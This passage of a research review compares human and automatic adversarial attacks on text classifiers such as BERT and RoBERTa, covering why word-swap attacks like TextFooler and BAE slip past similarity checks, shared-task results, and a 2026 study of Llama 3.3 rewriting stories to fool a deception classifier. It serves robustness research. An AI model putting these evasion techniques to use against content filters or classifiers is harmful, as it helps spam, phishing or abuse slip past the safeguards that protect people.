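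The answer format explains some of the difference from the earlier studies. Only 27% of the altered reviews scored 4 or 5, which seems to contradict the 60% that Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants suspected. Tonni and colleagues point out that 71% scored above 1, which is closer to 60%. But 61% of the genuine reviews also scored above 1, and Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants suspected only 21% of genuine texts, so counting every score above 1 as suspicion doesn't reconcile the results. Both studies find that altered texts look more suspicious on average and that many of them pass as normal.

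### Why the programs pick bad substitutes

Automatic attacks can change a text's meaning partly because most words have several senses. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means "express a good opinion of", and WordNet's synonym for that sense is "commend". WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate" for another sense, "push for something". PWWS puts all these words into one pool of possible replacements. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in successful attacks on a BERT news classifier. They found that 20.2% used a synonym for the right sense and 75.4% used a synonym for a different one. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

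The true figure is probably a little higher than 20%. A program guessed the sense of each original word, and such programs make mistakes. WordNet also divides senses finely, so a synonym for a neighbouring sense will sometimes fit. Even so, correcting for these problems seems unlikely to raise the figure to a large majority.

TextFooler looks for nearby words in a space of word vectors instead. Besides opposites, ordinary word vectors also place sibling terms close together, meaning different members of one category, such as two professions or two years. TextFooler's adjusted vectors push opposites apart, and Chiang and Lee confirmed that this works. They measured how well vector similarity separates right-sense synonyms from other kinds of word, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance:

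| Words to tell apart from right-sense synonyms | Score |
|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.980 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms for a different sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The last score is below 0.5 because the vectors often place "recommends" closer to "recommend" than any synonym is. Raising the minimum similarity therefore favours swaps that keep the meaning but break the grammar.

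Good replacement words are also scarce. Among the 30 words nearest to a given word in TextFooler's vector space, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms for the sense used in the text, 1.01 synonyms for other senses and 1.55 forms of the same word. They call the other 27 or so mostly unrelated, but nobody rated them, and a word can be an acceptable substitute without being a WordNet synonym. Hauser and colleagues' readers accepted about a quarter of the swaps that TextFooler actually made.

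Attacks that take their substitutes from BERT are worse at keeping the meaning, since words that fit the sentence needn't be synonyms. Hauser and colleagues showed how much BAE relies on such words by adding TextFooler's word-similarity limit to it, although that limit still lets through many bad swaps. BAE's success rate fell from 14.3% to 0.3% on news stories and from 31.5% to 0.4% on business reviews.

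The search itself makes the problem worse, because a model usually handles a common synonym correctly, so the attack keeps trying candidates until it reaches a stranger one. In the news stories, the words that TextFooler replaced had appeared a median of 736 times in the model's training data, compared with 18 for their replacements.

### How one decisive word slips past the similarity check

Most of these attacks also compare the whole sentence before and after a swap. Some simplified arithmetic shows why this check often misses a reversal of meaning.

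Suppose the check represents each word as an arrow of length 1 and adds the arrows together to represent the text. Its similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two texts' arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If a text has n unrelated words and an attack replaces one of them, the score is

similarity = 1 − (1 − c) / n

where c is the similarity between the old word and the new one. The review "The plot is dull and the whole ending feels rushed" has ten words. Here are three replacements for "dull", with invented values of c:

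| Replacement | Similarity to "dull" (c) | Similarity of the two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| tedious | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| gripping | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| municipal | 0.0 | 0.90 |

TextFooler's limit is a cosine of about 0.88, so all three would pass. "Gripping" reverses the reviewer's opinion of the plot, yet it scores only 0.02 less than "tedious". In a 200-word review, even "municipal" would score 0.995. TextFooler's adjusted vectors would probably have excluded "gripping" earlier, but an attack that gets its candidates from BERT doesn't have this filter.

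Real sentence encoders do more than add up words, but they share this weakness. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news texts and measured how similar the results were to the originals with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. With random common words, the average score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often set their minimum score at around 0.85 or lower.

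TextFooler weakens the check further by comparing each new version with the previous one instead of the original. In the example above, every swap with a c of 0.6 scores 0.96 against the version before it. After six such swaps, the similarity to the original is only 0.76, even though each swap passed the check.

Hauser and colleagues measured how TextFooler's sentence check affected its success rate. The check its developers wrote made little difference, lowering the rate from 88.8% to 85.0% on news stories and from 91.4% to 90.5% on business reviews. When the team kept the same limit but compared each altered version with the original text, the rates fell to 25.0% and 49.2%.

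### What survives stricter limits

Morris and colleagues used people's judgements to set new limits for TextFooler. They asked crowdworkers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and found that a minimum word similarity of 0.90 was about right, compared with TextFooler's 0.5. They then generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and found that people on average agreed that the meaning survived at 0.98. They measured sentence similarity with a different, BERT-based encoder, so 0.98 isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's limit. They also rejected any swap that added an error LanguageTool could detect.

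| Task (all against BERT) | Success before | Success after | Meaning before (1 to 5) | Meaning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Inference, image captions | 94.5% | 7.2% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Inference, mixed sources | 95.1% | 14.8% | Not rated | Not rated |

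Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, and the meaning ratings rose to about the pass mark. People also found the altered short reviews harder to spot, identifying texts correctly 58.8% of the time instead of 69.2%. The word limit caused most of the fall in success. Without it, success on long film reviews rose back to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence limit and 15.0% without the grammar check.

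LanguageTool found no new grammatical errors in the stricter attack's output, but only because the attack had already rejected every error that LanguageTool could find. Chiang and Lee often found verbs in the wrong form when they read the attack's output. Requiring a high similarity between the original word and its replacement favours such swaps, and LanguageTool tends to miss them.

The new success rates don't show how many of TextFooler's original successes were valid, because a strict limit also blocks good swaps. Hauser and colleagues' readers had accepted some swaps with scores well below 0.90. The success rate also depends heavily on the limits chosen. In their tests, TextFooler succeeded on 22.5% of news stories with a word limit of 0.7 and a sentence limit of 0.85, but on 7.5% with limits of 0.8 and 0.90.

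Some of the remaining successes are real errors by the model. One negative review begins "Skip the film" and advises readers to buy the soundtrack CD instead. When the stricter attack changed "film" to "films", BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive, a mistake no careful reader would make. Models also did badly on the examples that passed the checks for *Adversarial GLUE*. ELECTRA, a successor to BERT, averaged 93.2 on the ordinary versions of the tasks and 41.7 on the adversarial ones. The lower score doesn't measure how often valid attacks succeed, because Wang and colleagues kept machine-made examples only if they had fooled several models, and about 15% of the set came from people's examples or templates.

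### A winning score for texts that had lost their meaning

A 2024 contest compared automatic and human judgements of the same attacks. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how six teams tried to fool systems that detect misinformation. The main ranking multiplied three numbers for each text: whether the classifier changed its answer (1 or 0), how similar the meaning was to the original, and how similar the spelling was. The meaning score came from BLEURT, a program that estimates how alike two sentences are in meaning.

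The organisers then took 100 successful examples per team from the fact-checking task, where the classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim. They chose this task because even a tiny edit can change the answer. Two people judged whether each text had kept its meaning, changed it or stopped making sense, and a third settled disagreements. The last column below multiplies the success rate by the share of examples that kept their meaning.

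| Team | Main kind of edit | Classifier fooled | BLEURT score | Meaning kept, according to people | Fooled with meaning kept, per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50 |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, word swaps | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65 |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, split words | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62 |
| Palöri | Word swaps | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14 |
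| OpenFact | Word swaps and insertions | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11 |
| TextTrojaners | Word swaps and removals | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7 |

OpenFact won the main ranking across all five tasks, and SINAI came last. On fact-checking, people's judgements almost reversed that order. TextTrojaners scored higher than MMU_NLP on BLEURT, but people found that TextTrojaners had kept the meaning in 7% of cases, compared with 96% for MMU_NLP.

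The winning team, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), report in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* that their automatic meaning scores were 0.68 to 0.86 across the tasks, compared with a share of only 0.11 in the manual review. When they sorted a sample of their edits by hand, about half introduced false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed a statement, as when "did not have a soundtrack" became "did include a soundtrack". Only about 15% fully kept the meaning.

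"Athlete" and "maid" are sibling terms, and the new sentence is fluent and grammatical. But if the evidence describes Teck as an athlete, the original claim is true and the altered one is false. A classifier that changes its answer from "supported" to "refuted" is then correct, but the contest counted this as a successful attack.

Lewoniewski and colleagues suggest two reasons for the high automatic scores. BLEURT may be less sensitive to such changes than people are, and it splits long texts into sentences and averages the results. If five unchanged sentences each score 1.0 and a sixth, with its meaning reversed, scores 0.3, the average is still 0.88. They also point out that their texts averaged about six sentences, so most of the meaning survived. In fact-checking, however, one altered sentence can decide the answer.

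The 11% figure is for fact-checking and doesn't necessarily apply to film reviews. People also disagreed fairly often, with an agreement score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But that much disagreement can't account for the gap between 11% and 99%.

### Why the attacks' developers reported better results

The developers used small groups of readers, often only two or three people. This makes their results less certain, but it doesn't explain why those results were consistently better than everyone else's.

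The attacks' developers seem to have reported better results than outside researchers mainly because they asked different questions. Their headline figures were mostly about labels, and TextFooler's label result has held up fairly well. Jin and colleagues reported 92% agreement on film reviews, and Dyrmishi and colleagues later found 85.9%, close to the figure they found for unaltered texts. Outside researchers got much worse results when they asked about meaning. It was a mistake to treat a good label score as evidence that an attack also preserved meaning.

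Some developers asked judges whether the original and altered texts were similar. Morris and colleagues think this question inflates the scores of synonym attacks, because people tend to call two passages similar if they share most of their words, even when they mean different things. Jin and colleagues' judges gave TextFooler's versions of short film reviews an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. When Morris and colleagues asked directly whether the changes preserved the meaning, TextFooler's versions of such reviews scored 3.37 out of 5.

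Presentation also affects readers' judgments. Someone comparing two long reviews may miss a bad word swap, so both Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues highlighted the changed words. But highlighting could make readers fussier than they would normally be. Crowdworkers also need clear instructions. In a trial run, many of Hauser and colleagues' workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. The team then added a note explaining that it isn't enough for both words to fit the sentence.

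### When keeping the label is enough

One defense of these attacks is that a sentiment classifier only has to get the sentiment right. If a reader would still call the review with "clever smithereens" negative and the model classifies it as positive, the model has made an error, even if the rest of the meaning has changed. This argument is good and fits the definition of an adversarial example. For sentiment analysis, it makes Dyrmishi and colleagues' 72% a fairer measure of validity than Hauser and colleagues' estimate of 1% to 4%.

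The reply is limited because label scores miss some of the damage. With only two labels, a reader who can't make sense of a text will still guess the right one half the time. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study rated the clarity of altered texts 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for unaltered ones. In fact-checking or inference, a change of meaning is also much more likely to change the label.

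Another reply is that an attacker may not care how the text reads. Tonni and colleagues recount a 2022 argument by Chen and colleagues that someone who wants to get an offensive message past a filter only needs readers to understand the insult. The look-alike characters in the 2024 contest suit this purpose well, as long as readers don't mind the odd letter shapes. However, a fake review or a phishing email has to seem normal. Even a careless spammer needs to get the message across, so this reply may justify bad grammar, but not changes in meaning such as "professional maid".

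A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker. If each altered message has an independent 10% chance of getting past a filter, someone who sends 20 different messages has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Hauser and colleagues argue that, for researchers, a 10% to 20% success rate with valid, well-analysed examples would be worth far more than 80% to 90% with nonsensical words.

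### Language models as writers and judges

Large language models could remove one cause of bad swaps, because they can use the whole sentence to work out which sense of a word applies. In the 2024 contest, the TurQUaz team tried using Llama 3 and Mistral to paraphrase texts, choose words to change and check whether an attack would work. None of these approaches beat the team's genetic search over character edits. Those models are now old, and newer attacks such as *From Insight to Exploit* produce natural-sounding text. But natural-sounding text may not keep the original meaning, and readers are less likely to notice a changed fact in a fluent sentence than an obvious error like "a grates, lanky flick".

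Language models can also act as judges. Tonni and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how suspicious each review looked, and it was better at detecting altered reviews than at predicting how suspicious people would find them. Older automatic similarity measures correlated only weakly with people's ratings, at 0.14 or less. The team's best predictor, which combined GPT-4's ratings with many other features, reached 0.515.

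They then made TextFooler reject any version that this predictor scored as too suspicious. Crowdworkers chose the new version as more human-looking in 18 of 23 pairs. This small test is encouraging for naturalness, but the crowdworkers did not judge whether the new versions kept the original meaning.

A study that asked readers about both the label and the meaning of the same texts would settle most of the remaining dispute. It should include a random sample of an attack's normal output, unaltered texts to show how often readers disagree anyway, and edits made by people, as *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* did for film reviews. Readers should choose a label before they see the original, then judge the meaning with the changes highlighted. Multiplying each result by the attack success rate would give the number of valid errors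 per 100 texts. A language model could do the judging once its judgments matched people's on pairs like "athlete" and "maid", where BLEURT's scores were misleading.

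## Who fools the same system more often

In five comparisons between 2017 and 2026, people and programs attacked the same systems, and neither did better every time. People won clearly in 2017. In 2018, crowdworkers and an algorithm tied on single sentences, but the algorithm's search-and-replace rules caused far more errors than experts' rules did. In 2019, a largely machine-written entry won a fact-checking contest. In 2021, two algorithms easily beat people at swapping words in film reviews. In 2026, people and a language model succeeded about equally often overall, but almost all of the model's successes came in one half of the task.

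### Hand-edited film reviews, 2017

Four teams attacked the same six film-review classifiers in the contest that Ettinger and colleagues ran. Teams from Utrecht and Ohio State edited sentences by hand, while teams from Melbourne and VTeX, a company in Vilnius, generated theirs by machine. Two of the classifiers counted words and short phrases, three were convolutional networks, and one was a network that combined words according to the grammar of the sentence.

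Each team's score was an average over the N targets, and a pair broke a target that got exactly one of its two sentences right:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ accuracyᵢ × (pairs that broke system i ÷ all the team's pairs)

The weighting gave more credit for breaking more accurate systems. If 40% of a team's pairs broke a system, that system added 32 to the average if its accuracy was 80%, but only 24 if its accuracy was 60%.

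*BIBI System Description* (Li, Cohn and Baldwin, 2017) explains how the Melbourne attack worked and gives the break rates for each target. The "practice target" below is the convolutional network the Melbourne team used to develop its attack.

| Team | Method | Score | Break rate, practice target | Break rate, average of other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | Editing by hand | 31.17 | 39.8% | 36.7% |
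| Ohio State | Editing by hand | 28.66 | 39.4% | 35.7% |
| Melbourne | Reinforcement learning and word swaps | 19.28 | 39.3% | 22.9% |
| VTeX | Text generator | 7.48 | 7.2% | 9.5% |

The Melbourne attack matched the human teams on its practice target but fell well behind on the other five. The human teams had seen the systems' answers only to a different set of sentences, yet their edits worked about equally well on all six systems. An attack that learns one model's quirks may therefore match people on that model but do worse on others.

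The Melbourne attack used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program learns by trial and error which choices lead to the most reward. It had two stages:

1. The program treated each sentence as a game and decided, word by word, whether to keep or remove each one. Its reward was the change this caused in the practice target's error, less a penalty for each word removed. Over many games, it learned which words the classifier depended on.
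2. It then replaced those words instead of removing them. It tried synonyms from WordNet and checked their effect on the classifier. It also looked for opposites that the classifier failed to recognise as opposites, so that the correct answer changed but the classifier's answer didn't.

Li and colleagues had first tried to search directly for the best altered sentence, but this produced nonsense. The two-stage version still needed a lot of manual work. They removed garbled sentences, corrected small errors such as a missing "the", and rejected sentences whose sentiment was wrong or unclear, such as "I don't like this lovely movie", which is contradictory unless ironic. They also dropped pairs that had only a small effect on the practice target, because these seemed unlikely to fool anyone else's system.

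Only 42 pairs remained from 521 sentences (about 8%). Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't call the automatic approach a success because it works on so few sentences.

VTeX generated its sentences without using a classifier. The team trained a network to reproduce film-review sentences, then made three versions of it by training further on positive reviews, negative reviews or both. They hoped the positive version would make a sentence more favourable and the negative version would make it more critical. Half of the output contained placeholders for unknown words, and many other sentences came out unchanged. About 150 had real changes, and the team picked 100 of these by hand.

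People filtered both machine-made sets, which probably made the sets look better than the raw output would have. But the Melbourne team had removed doubtful labels, while the contest accepted the human teams' labels without checking them. An incorrect label can create a false success, because the contest counts a break when a system gets the original right and also correctly classifies a mislabelled edit.

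The percentages may also be too low. Melbourne's rate of 39.28% would mean 16.5 of its 42 pairs, which is impossible, but it matches 33 out of 84 sentences. If the calculation divided broken pairs by the number of sentences, every team's true rate was about twice the published one, though the ranking would stay the same.

### Crowdworkers against back-translation, 2018

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a more even comparison, in which people and an automatic method had to reword the same texts without changing the meaning. The texts were 100 questions about images and 100 sentences from film reviews, all of which the target models had gotten right.

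Three crowdworkers tried to reword each text. Each had ten attempts, saw immediately whether the model's answer had changed, and chose the successful version closest to the original. The algorithm selected the paraphrase with the best meaning score among those that fooled the model. In a third condition, crowdworkers saw the algorithm's five best candidates and picked the closest one. At least ten other people then rated each result's similarity in meaning to the original from 1 to 5, and results with a median of 4 or more counted as equivalent.

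| Attacker | Image questions, successes in 300 | Film reviews, successes in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers writing their own | 101 | 76 |
| Algorithm | 108 | 78 |
| People choosing from the algorithm's candidates | 135 | 99 |

The first two rows are effectively a tie. For image questions, only the crowdworker succeeded in 47 comparisons and only the algorithm in 54. For film reviews, the counts were 45 and 47. These differences could easily be due to chance. The algorithm produced one best paraphrase per text, which the team compared with three workers' attempts, so its totals represent about 36 and 26 successes in 100.

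Having people choose among the algorithm's paraphrases improved its results by about a quarter. The meaning score often ranked a bad paraphrase first when the top five included a good one, which people could easily spot. On both tasks, this combination beat crowdworkers who wrote their own versions, which is better evidence for combining people and algorithms than for using either alone.

The results don't show why people failed, because a worker who never fooled the model and one who fooled it by changing the meaning both count as failures. Better feedback might help with the first problem, and more careful writers might help with the second.

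### Experts' rules against machine rules

Before reviewing the search-and-replace rules of Ribeiro and colleagues, the 26 experts wrote rules of their own. They could see how many errors each rule caused and which texts it changed. They could submit up to ten rules and had about 15 minutes for each task. To keep the comparison fair, the study counted only the first ten machine-made rules that each expert accepted.

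| Rules | Image questions, correct answers made wrong | Film reviews, correct answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' own | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Machine-made, accepted by the experts | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Both together | 15.7% | 12.5% |

The machine-made rules caused almost five times as many errors as the experts' rules on image questions and over three times as many on film reviews. Adding the experts' rules to the machine-made ones raised the total by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the experts' rules caused few errors that the machine-made rules had not already caused.

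This task suits a program particularly well because it can test thousands of candidate rules on every text. Many of the best rules also used parts of speech, such as "what" followed by any noun. Only half of the experts tried such a rule for image questions and 36% for film reviews, though more practice might have helped them.

Experts also screened the machine-made rules in the comparison and rejected more than half of those for image questions, so the 14.2% comes from a machine search followed by expert review. The experts judged their own rules too, but nobody else checked whether they had been too lenient.

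### Fact-checking claims, 2019

Machine-made rules did much worse when nobody filtered them. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, compared them with 61 rules the researchers wrote by hand after studying common patterns in the training data. One rule changed "X is a Y" into "There exists a Y called X". Of the 61 rules, 42 reversed the claim and its label.

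The targets were six fact-verification systems, which had to give the right answer and also find the Wikipedia sentences that justified it. The team scored attacks by potency:

potency = correct rate × average over systems of (1 − system's score)

A system's score is the share of claims for which it gets both the answer and the evidence right, though it needs no evidence when the right answer is "not enough information". The correct rate is the share of the attacker's claims that are grammatical, properly labelled and within the rules of the task. Raw potency is the potency before it is multiplied by the correct rate. If systems score an average of 20% on an attacker's claims, the raw potency is 80%. If only half of those claims are correct, the potency is 40%.

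| Source of claims | Raw potency | Correct rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by hand | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Unaltered claims | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Machine-made rules from 9,999 claims | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Machine-made rules from 1,000 claims | 53.9% | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| WordNet swaps and back-translation | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

The machine-made rules came from the method of Ribeiro and colleagues. They often replaced "a" with "the" or deleted "only", which can change whether a claim is true. Finding rules took over two months with the full set of claims and about a day with the smaller set. The hand-written rules did better mainly because far more of the claims they produced were correct. Their designers also had no 15-minute limit and could reverse the correct answer, which the machine-made rules were not supposed to do.

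Systems often failed even on the unaltered claims. Oddly, three of the attacks had lower potency than those claims. Multiplying by the correct rate assumes that systems fail equally often on correct and incorrect claims. If most failures involve incorrect claims, potency overstates how effective the attack is.

The FEVER 2.0 contest used the same measure. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports results for eight systems. Competitors could test samples of 50 claims on these systems twice a day before submitting up to 1,000. The raw figures in the table are potency divided by the correct rate, except for NbAuzDrLqg, whose team published its own.

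| Entry | How the claims were made | Raw potency | Correct rate | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | Mostly a language model, with some claims by people | 78.8% | 84.8% | 66.8% |
| CUNLP | Rules, word swaps and some writing by hand | 68.5% | 81.4% | 55.8% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | Writing by hand and a template | 79.66% | 64.71% | 51.54% |
| Organisers' baseline | Hand-written rules applied by program | 60.3% | 82.3% | 49.7% |

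NbAuzDrLqg, the entry with the most hand-written attack types, narrowly had the highest raw potency but fell to third once correctness counted. *TMLab* describes the winning entry, whose claims came mainly from a generator built on GPT-2, an early large language model. The generator produced claims from the text of two linked Wikipedia pages. People then chose the labels and added the evidence, so the labels didn't depend on the generator's accuracy. They also wrote some true claims to balance the set.

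The 51.54% covers both hand-written and template-generated claims, so it isn't a score for human writers alone. In *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, Kim and Allan (2019) explain that they wrote six of their seven types of claim by hand and used a template for the seventh, which supplied 100 of the 203 claims. The template compared the areas of places, and one resulting claim was that the town of Nerva in Spain is larger than the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. To refute this, a system has to find the area of the Spanish province that contains Nerva, although the claim doesn't mention the province.

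The template claims were also better made. Annotators accepted 36 of the 47 they judged, compared with 13 of the 42 claims that Kim and Allan wrote by hand as attacks. Annotators accepted all 12 of the team's other hand-written claims, which the team added only to balance the labels.

None of the eight systems gave both the right answer and the right evidence for any correct template claim. The organisers' breakdown doesn't cover the hand-written attacks, because it leaves out attack types with five or fewer correct claims. The contest therefore provides little evidence of how often hand-written claims fool these systems.

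A system in this contest can also fail after choosing the right answer. On one type of claim from TMLab, the systems chose the right answer 43% of the time but scored zero because they never found the right evidence. Those answers would have counted as successes for a classifier that didn't have to provide evidence.

### Word swaps in film reviews, 2021

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* is the best source for a direct comparison under identical editing rules. The study had 43 crowdworkers and four algorithms attack the same 170 film reviews. The target was a version of RoBERTa with 125 million parameters and 93.8% accuracy on the task. Both sides could replace words but not add or delete any.

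The crowdworkers first practised on easier tasks. They then had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes per review, while trying to keep the meaning and grammar intact. After each round, they saw the classifier's new confidence. The interface also coloured each word by how much the classifier depended on it. The crowdworkers took an average of 111 minutes to attack four reviews.

An independent group rated the sentiment of the resulting reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). An average below 3 counted as negative and one above 3 as positive. The study reports the share of successful attacks that kept the original sentiment. Multiplying that share by the success rate gives an estimate of valid successes per 100 reviews.

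| Attacker | Success rate | Sentiment kept | Valid successes per 100 | Queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28 | 10.9 |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 38.2% | 86% | 33 | 3,558 |
| BAE, replacing words only | 43.0% | 82% | 35 | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82 | 140,956 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92 | 515 |

TextFooler and SememePSO fooled the system far more often than people, the genetic attack or BAE did. People had a higher raw success rate than the genetic attack and BAE, but a lower rate than either after the sentiment check. With only 170 reviews, the differences among these three could be due to chance.

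The products are also somewhat uncertain because the team excluded 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3. These came from the whole collection, including unaltered reviews and failed attacks. Some were probably successful attacks that had made a review neutral, which would reduce the number of valid successes. The study doesn't report how many of the excluded texts came from each attacker.

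People did surprisingly badly at preserving sentiment, given that the case for human writers rests largely on their control of meaning. Their successful edits moved the average rating by 1.15 points from the original, compared with 0.28 to 0.47 for the algorithms. This may be because the feedback rewarded any change that lowered the classifier's confidence, and the quickest way to lower its confidence that a review is negative is to make the review less negative. Workers who had already spent an hour on the task may have settled for such edits.

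An algorithm that changes only a few words can also easily pass a test of whether a long review keeps its sentiment. In one film review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". This reversed the opinion in that sentence, but readers still gave the whole review the lowest possible rating. The attack passed the sentiment test, although it would fail a test of whether the meaning stayed the same.

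The grammar results were mixed. LanguageTool found more errors than in the original in 34.7% of the human-edited reviews, compared with 22.4% for SememePSO, 37.1% for the genetic attack, 56.5% for TextFooler and 92.4% for BAE. Among successful edits that kept the sentiment, naturalness ratings on a five-point scale fell by 0.50 points for human edits, 0.67 for TextFooler and about 0.2 each for BAE and SememePSO, and rose by 0.16 for the genetic attack. None of the differences between people and the algorithms was statistically significant.

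The study emphasises that people needed only 10.9 queries, while algorithms needed hundreds or many thousands. But this count leaves out the queries used to colour the words, one for each word, or about 200 for a 200-word review. Including them would bring the human count much closer to those of BAE and TextFooler, though it would still be far below SememePSO's.

### Truths and lies rewritten, 2026

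*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, May 2026) compared people with Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 was well behind the strongest models of 2026, but it could rewrite a whole text, unlike the word-swapping algorithms of 2021.

The target was a classifier that labeled short personal stories as real memories or inventions. It was built on ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, and was right 78% of the time. Attackers had to get it to label true stories as invented or invented ones as true, without changing the main facts. Both sides had the same instructions and up to ten attempts, and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt. The team used only stories that the classifier had labeled correctly with at least 80% confidence.

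| Attacker | True story made to look invented | Invented story made to look true | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.2% | 52.7% | 117 of 223 (52%) |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.2% | 90.6% | 150 of 278 (54%) |

The nearly equal totals are misleading. Llama almost always made an invented story look true and almost never made a true one look invented, while people succeeded about half the time at each. Having more invented stories than true ones in its set also raised Llama's total. With equal numbers, its success rate would have been about 47%.

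Some of Llama's success came from the classifier's tendency to label even Llama's ordinary prose as "true". When the team asked Llama to paraphrase the stories, with no mention of deception, the label changed to "true" for 35.4% of the invented ones on the first attempt. The adversarial instructions raised that figure to 53.8%.

To check validity, 349 raters judged how realistically each text followed from a short summary of the original story. On a scale from 1 to 5, original stories averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and people's rewrites 3.15. The team dropped the lowest-rated human rewrites one at a time until there was no longer strong evidence that the human group differed from the originals. This removed 70 of the 293 human rewrites and none of Llama's.

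The success rates above exclude those 70. If they count as failures, people's rate falls from 52% to 40%. The team also excluded 52 of Llama's attempts for being too short, and counting those as failures lowers its rate from 54% to 45%.

This validity check isn't ideal for either side. A three-sentence summary can't show whether a rewrite has lost smaller details. Raters may also reward smooth writing, which would help Llama. Someone who deliberately makes a true story sound invented may make it seem less realistic even if the facts stay the same.

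Pfründer and colleagues describe the 2021 word-swap study as showing that human edits remained valid more often than automatic ones. In the study's sentiment results, however, 58% of human edits remained valid, compared with 82% to 93% of automatic ones. Automatic edits also remained valid more often in Pfründer and colleagues' own validity check.

### How often human writers get it wrong

Researchers often assumed that expert-written examples were valid. Thorne and colleagues point out that the scoring for several earlier sets of hand-written test sentences did not measure correctness, because the writers could be confident in their own work. Two of these sets came from the Utrecht and Ohio State teams that had led the 2017 contest.

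Later checks don't support that confidence. In the 2021 study, 42% of people's successful word swaps lost the original sentiment, excluding neutral results. In the fact-checking contest, annotators rejected 29 of 42 hand-written attack claims. In 2026, a team removed 70 of 293 rewrites, but this is weaker evidence because the team chose that number to make two groups similar and didn't judge each rewrite separately.

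Many of the fact-checking errors came from a single misunderstanding. According to Wikipedia, Arnold Droz-Farny stated a theorem in 1899, but it isn't clear whether he had a proof. Kim and Allan wrote the claim that he had proved it and labelled this "not enough information". They used the same reasoning for a group of claims, and annotators rejected 17 of the 20 they saw. The annotators accepted only 10 of the other 22 hand-written attack claims.

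Annotators also found 15 of the 42 claims ungrammatical, compared with 8 of the 47 from the template. A template can repeat one mistake many times, but it can also reuse wording that someone has already checked. A person who writes each claim separately can make a new error each time.

### Why the results differ

The editing rules explain part of the disagreement. In the 2021 study, the same crowdworkers fooled the classifier 80% of the time when they wrote a review from scratch. They succeeded 86% of the time when they could swap words without preserving meaning or grammar, and 49% when they had to preserve both. The 2017 teams could add words, delete them or reverse the sentiment, which left more room for human ideas. Allowing only word swaps removes much of that freedom and favours programs with long lists of substitutes.

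The number of tries also affects the comparison. SememePSO used about 140,000 queries for each valid success, far more than a person could make. The 2021 study warns that this may make a comparison of success rates misleading, and suggests limiting algorithms to as many tries as people get. The 2026 study set this limit for a language model and found similar overall success rates. Nobody has shown what TextFooler would achieve with ten or twenty queries, but on a long review it would use most of them to rank the words.

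The effect of skill is harder to assess. The winning teams in 2017 studied language professionally, while the 2018 and 2021 studies relied mainly on crowdworkers. But the 2018 experts wrote weak rules in 15 minutes, and the researchers who wrote rules for fact-checking did well with more time and knowledge of the data. In the 2021 study, academic researchers succeeded less often than crowdworkers at the strict word-swap task. They may have been more careful about meaning, but the study doesn't report how many of their edits were valid.

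Several of the "machine" results include human work. People selected or corrected both machine-made sets in 2017, approved the winning rules in 2018, and labelled the claims that won in 2019. There was no such help for the four algorithms of 2021, for Llama in 2026, or for the 2018 algorithm when it chose its own paraphrases. The 2018 study tested an algorithm with and without human choice, and human choice improved the results.

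Finally, each comparison tested validity differently. The 2017 contest relied on the attackers' own labels, which would have helped any team that made labeling mistakes. The 2018 study tested meaning directly and found a tie, while the 2021 study tested sentiment and found TextFooler far ahead of people. TextFooler's lead would probably shrink under a test of meaning, because *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* counts replacing "dullest" with "neatest" as valid if the review stays negative. People's score might fall too, since an edit that changes a review's sentiment has usually changed its meaning.

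## Which failures each side found and the other missed

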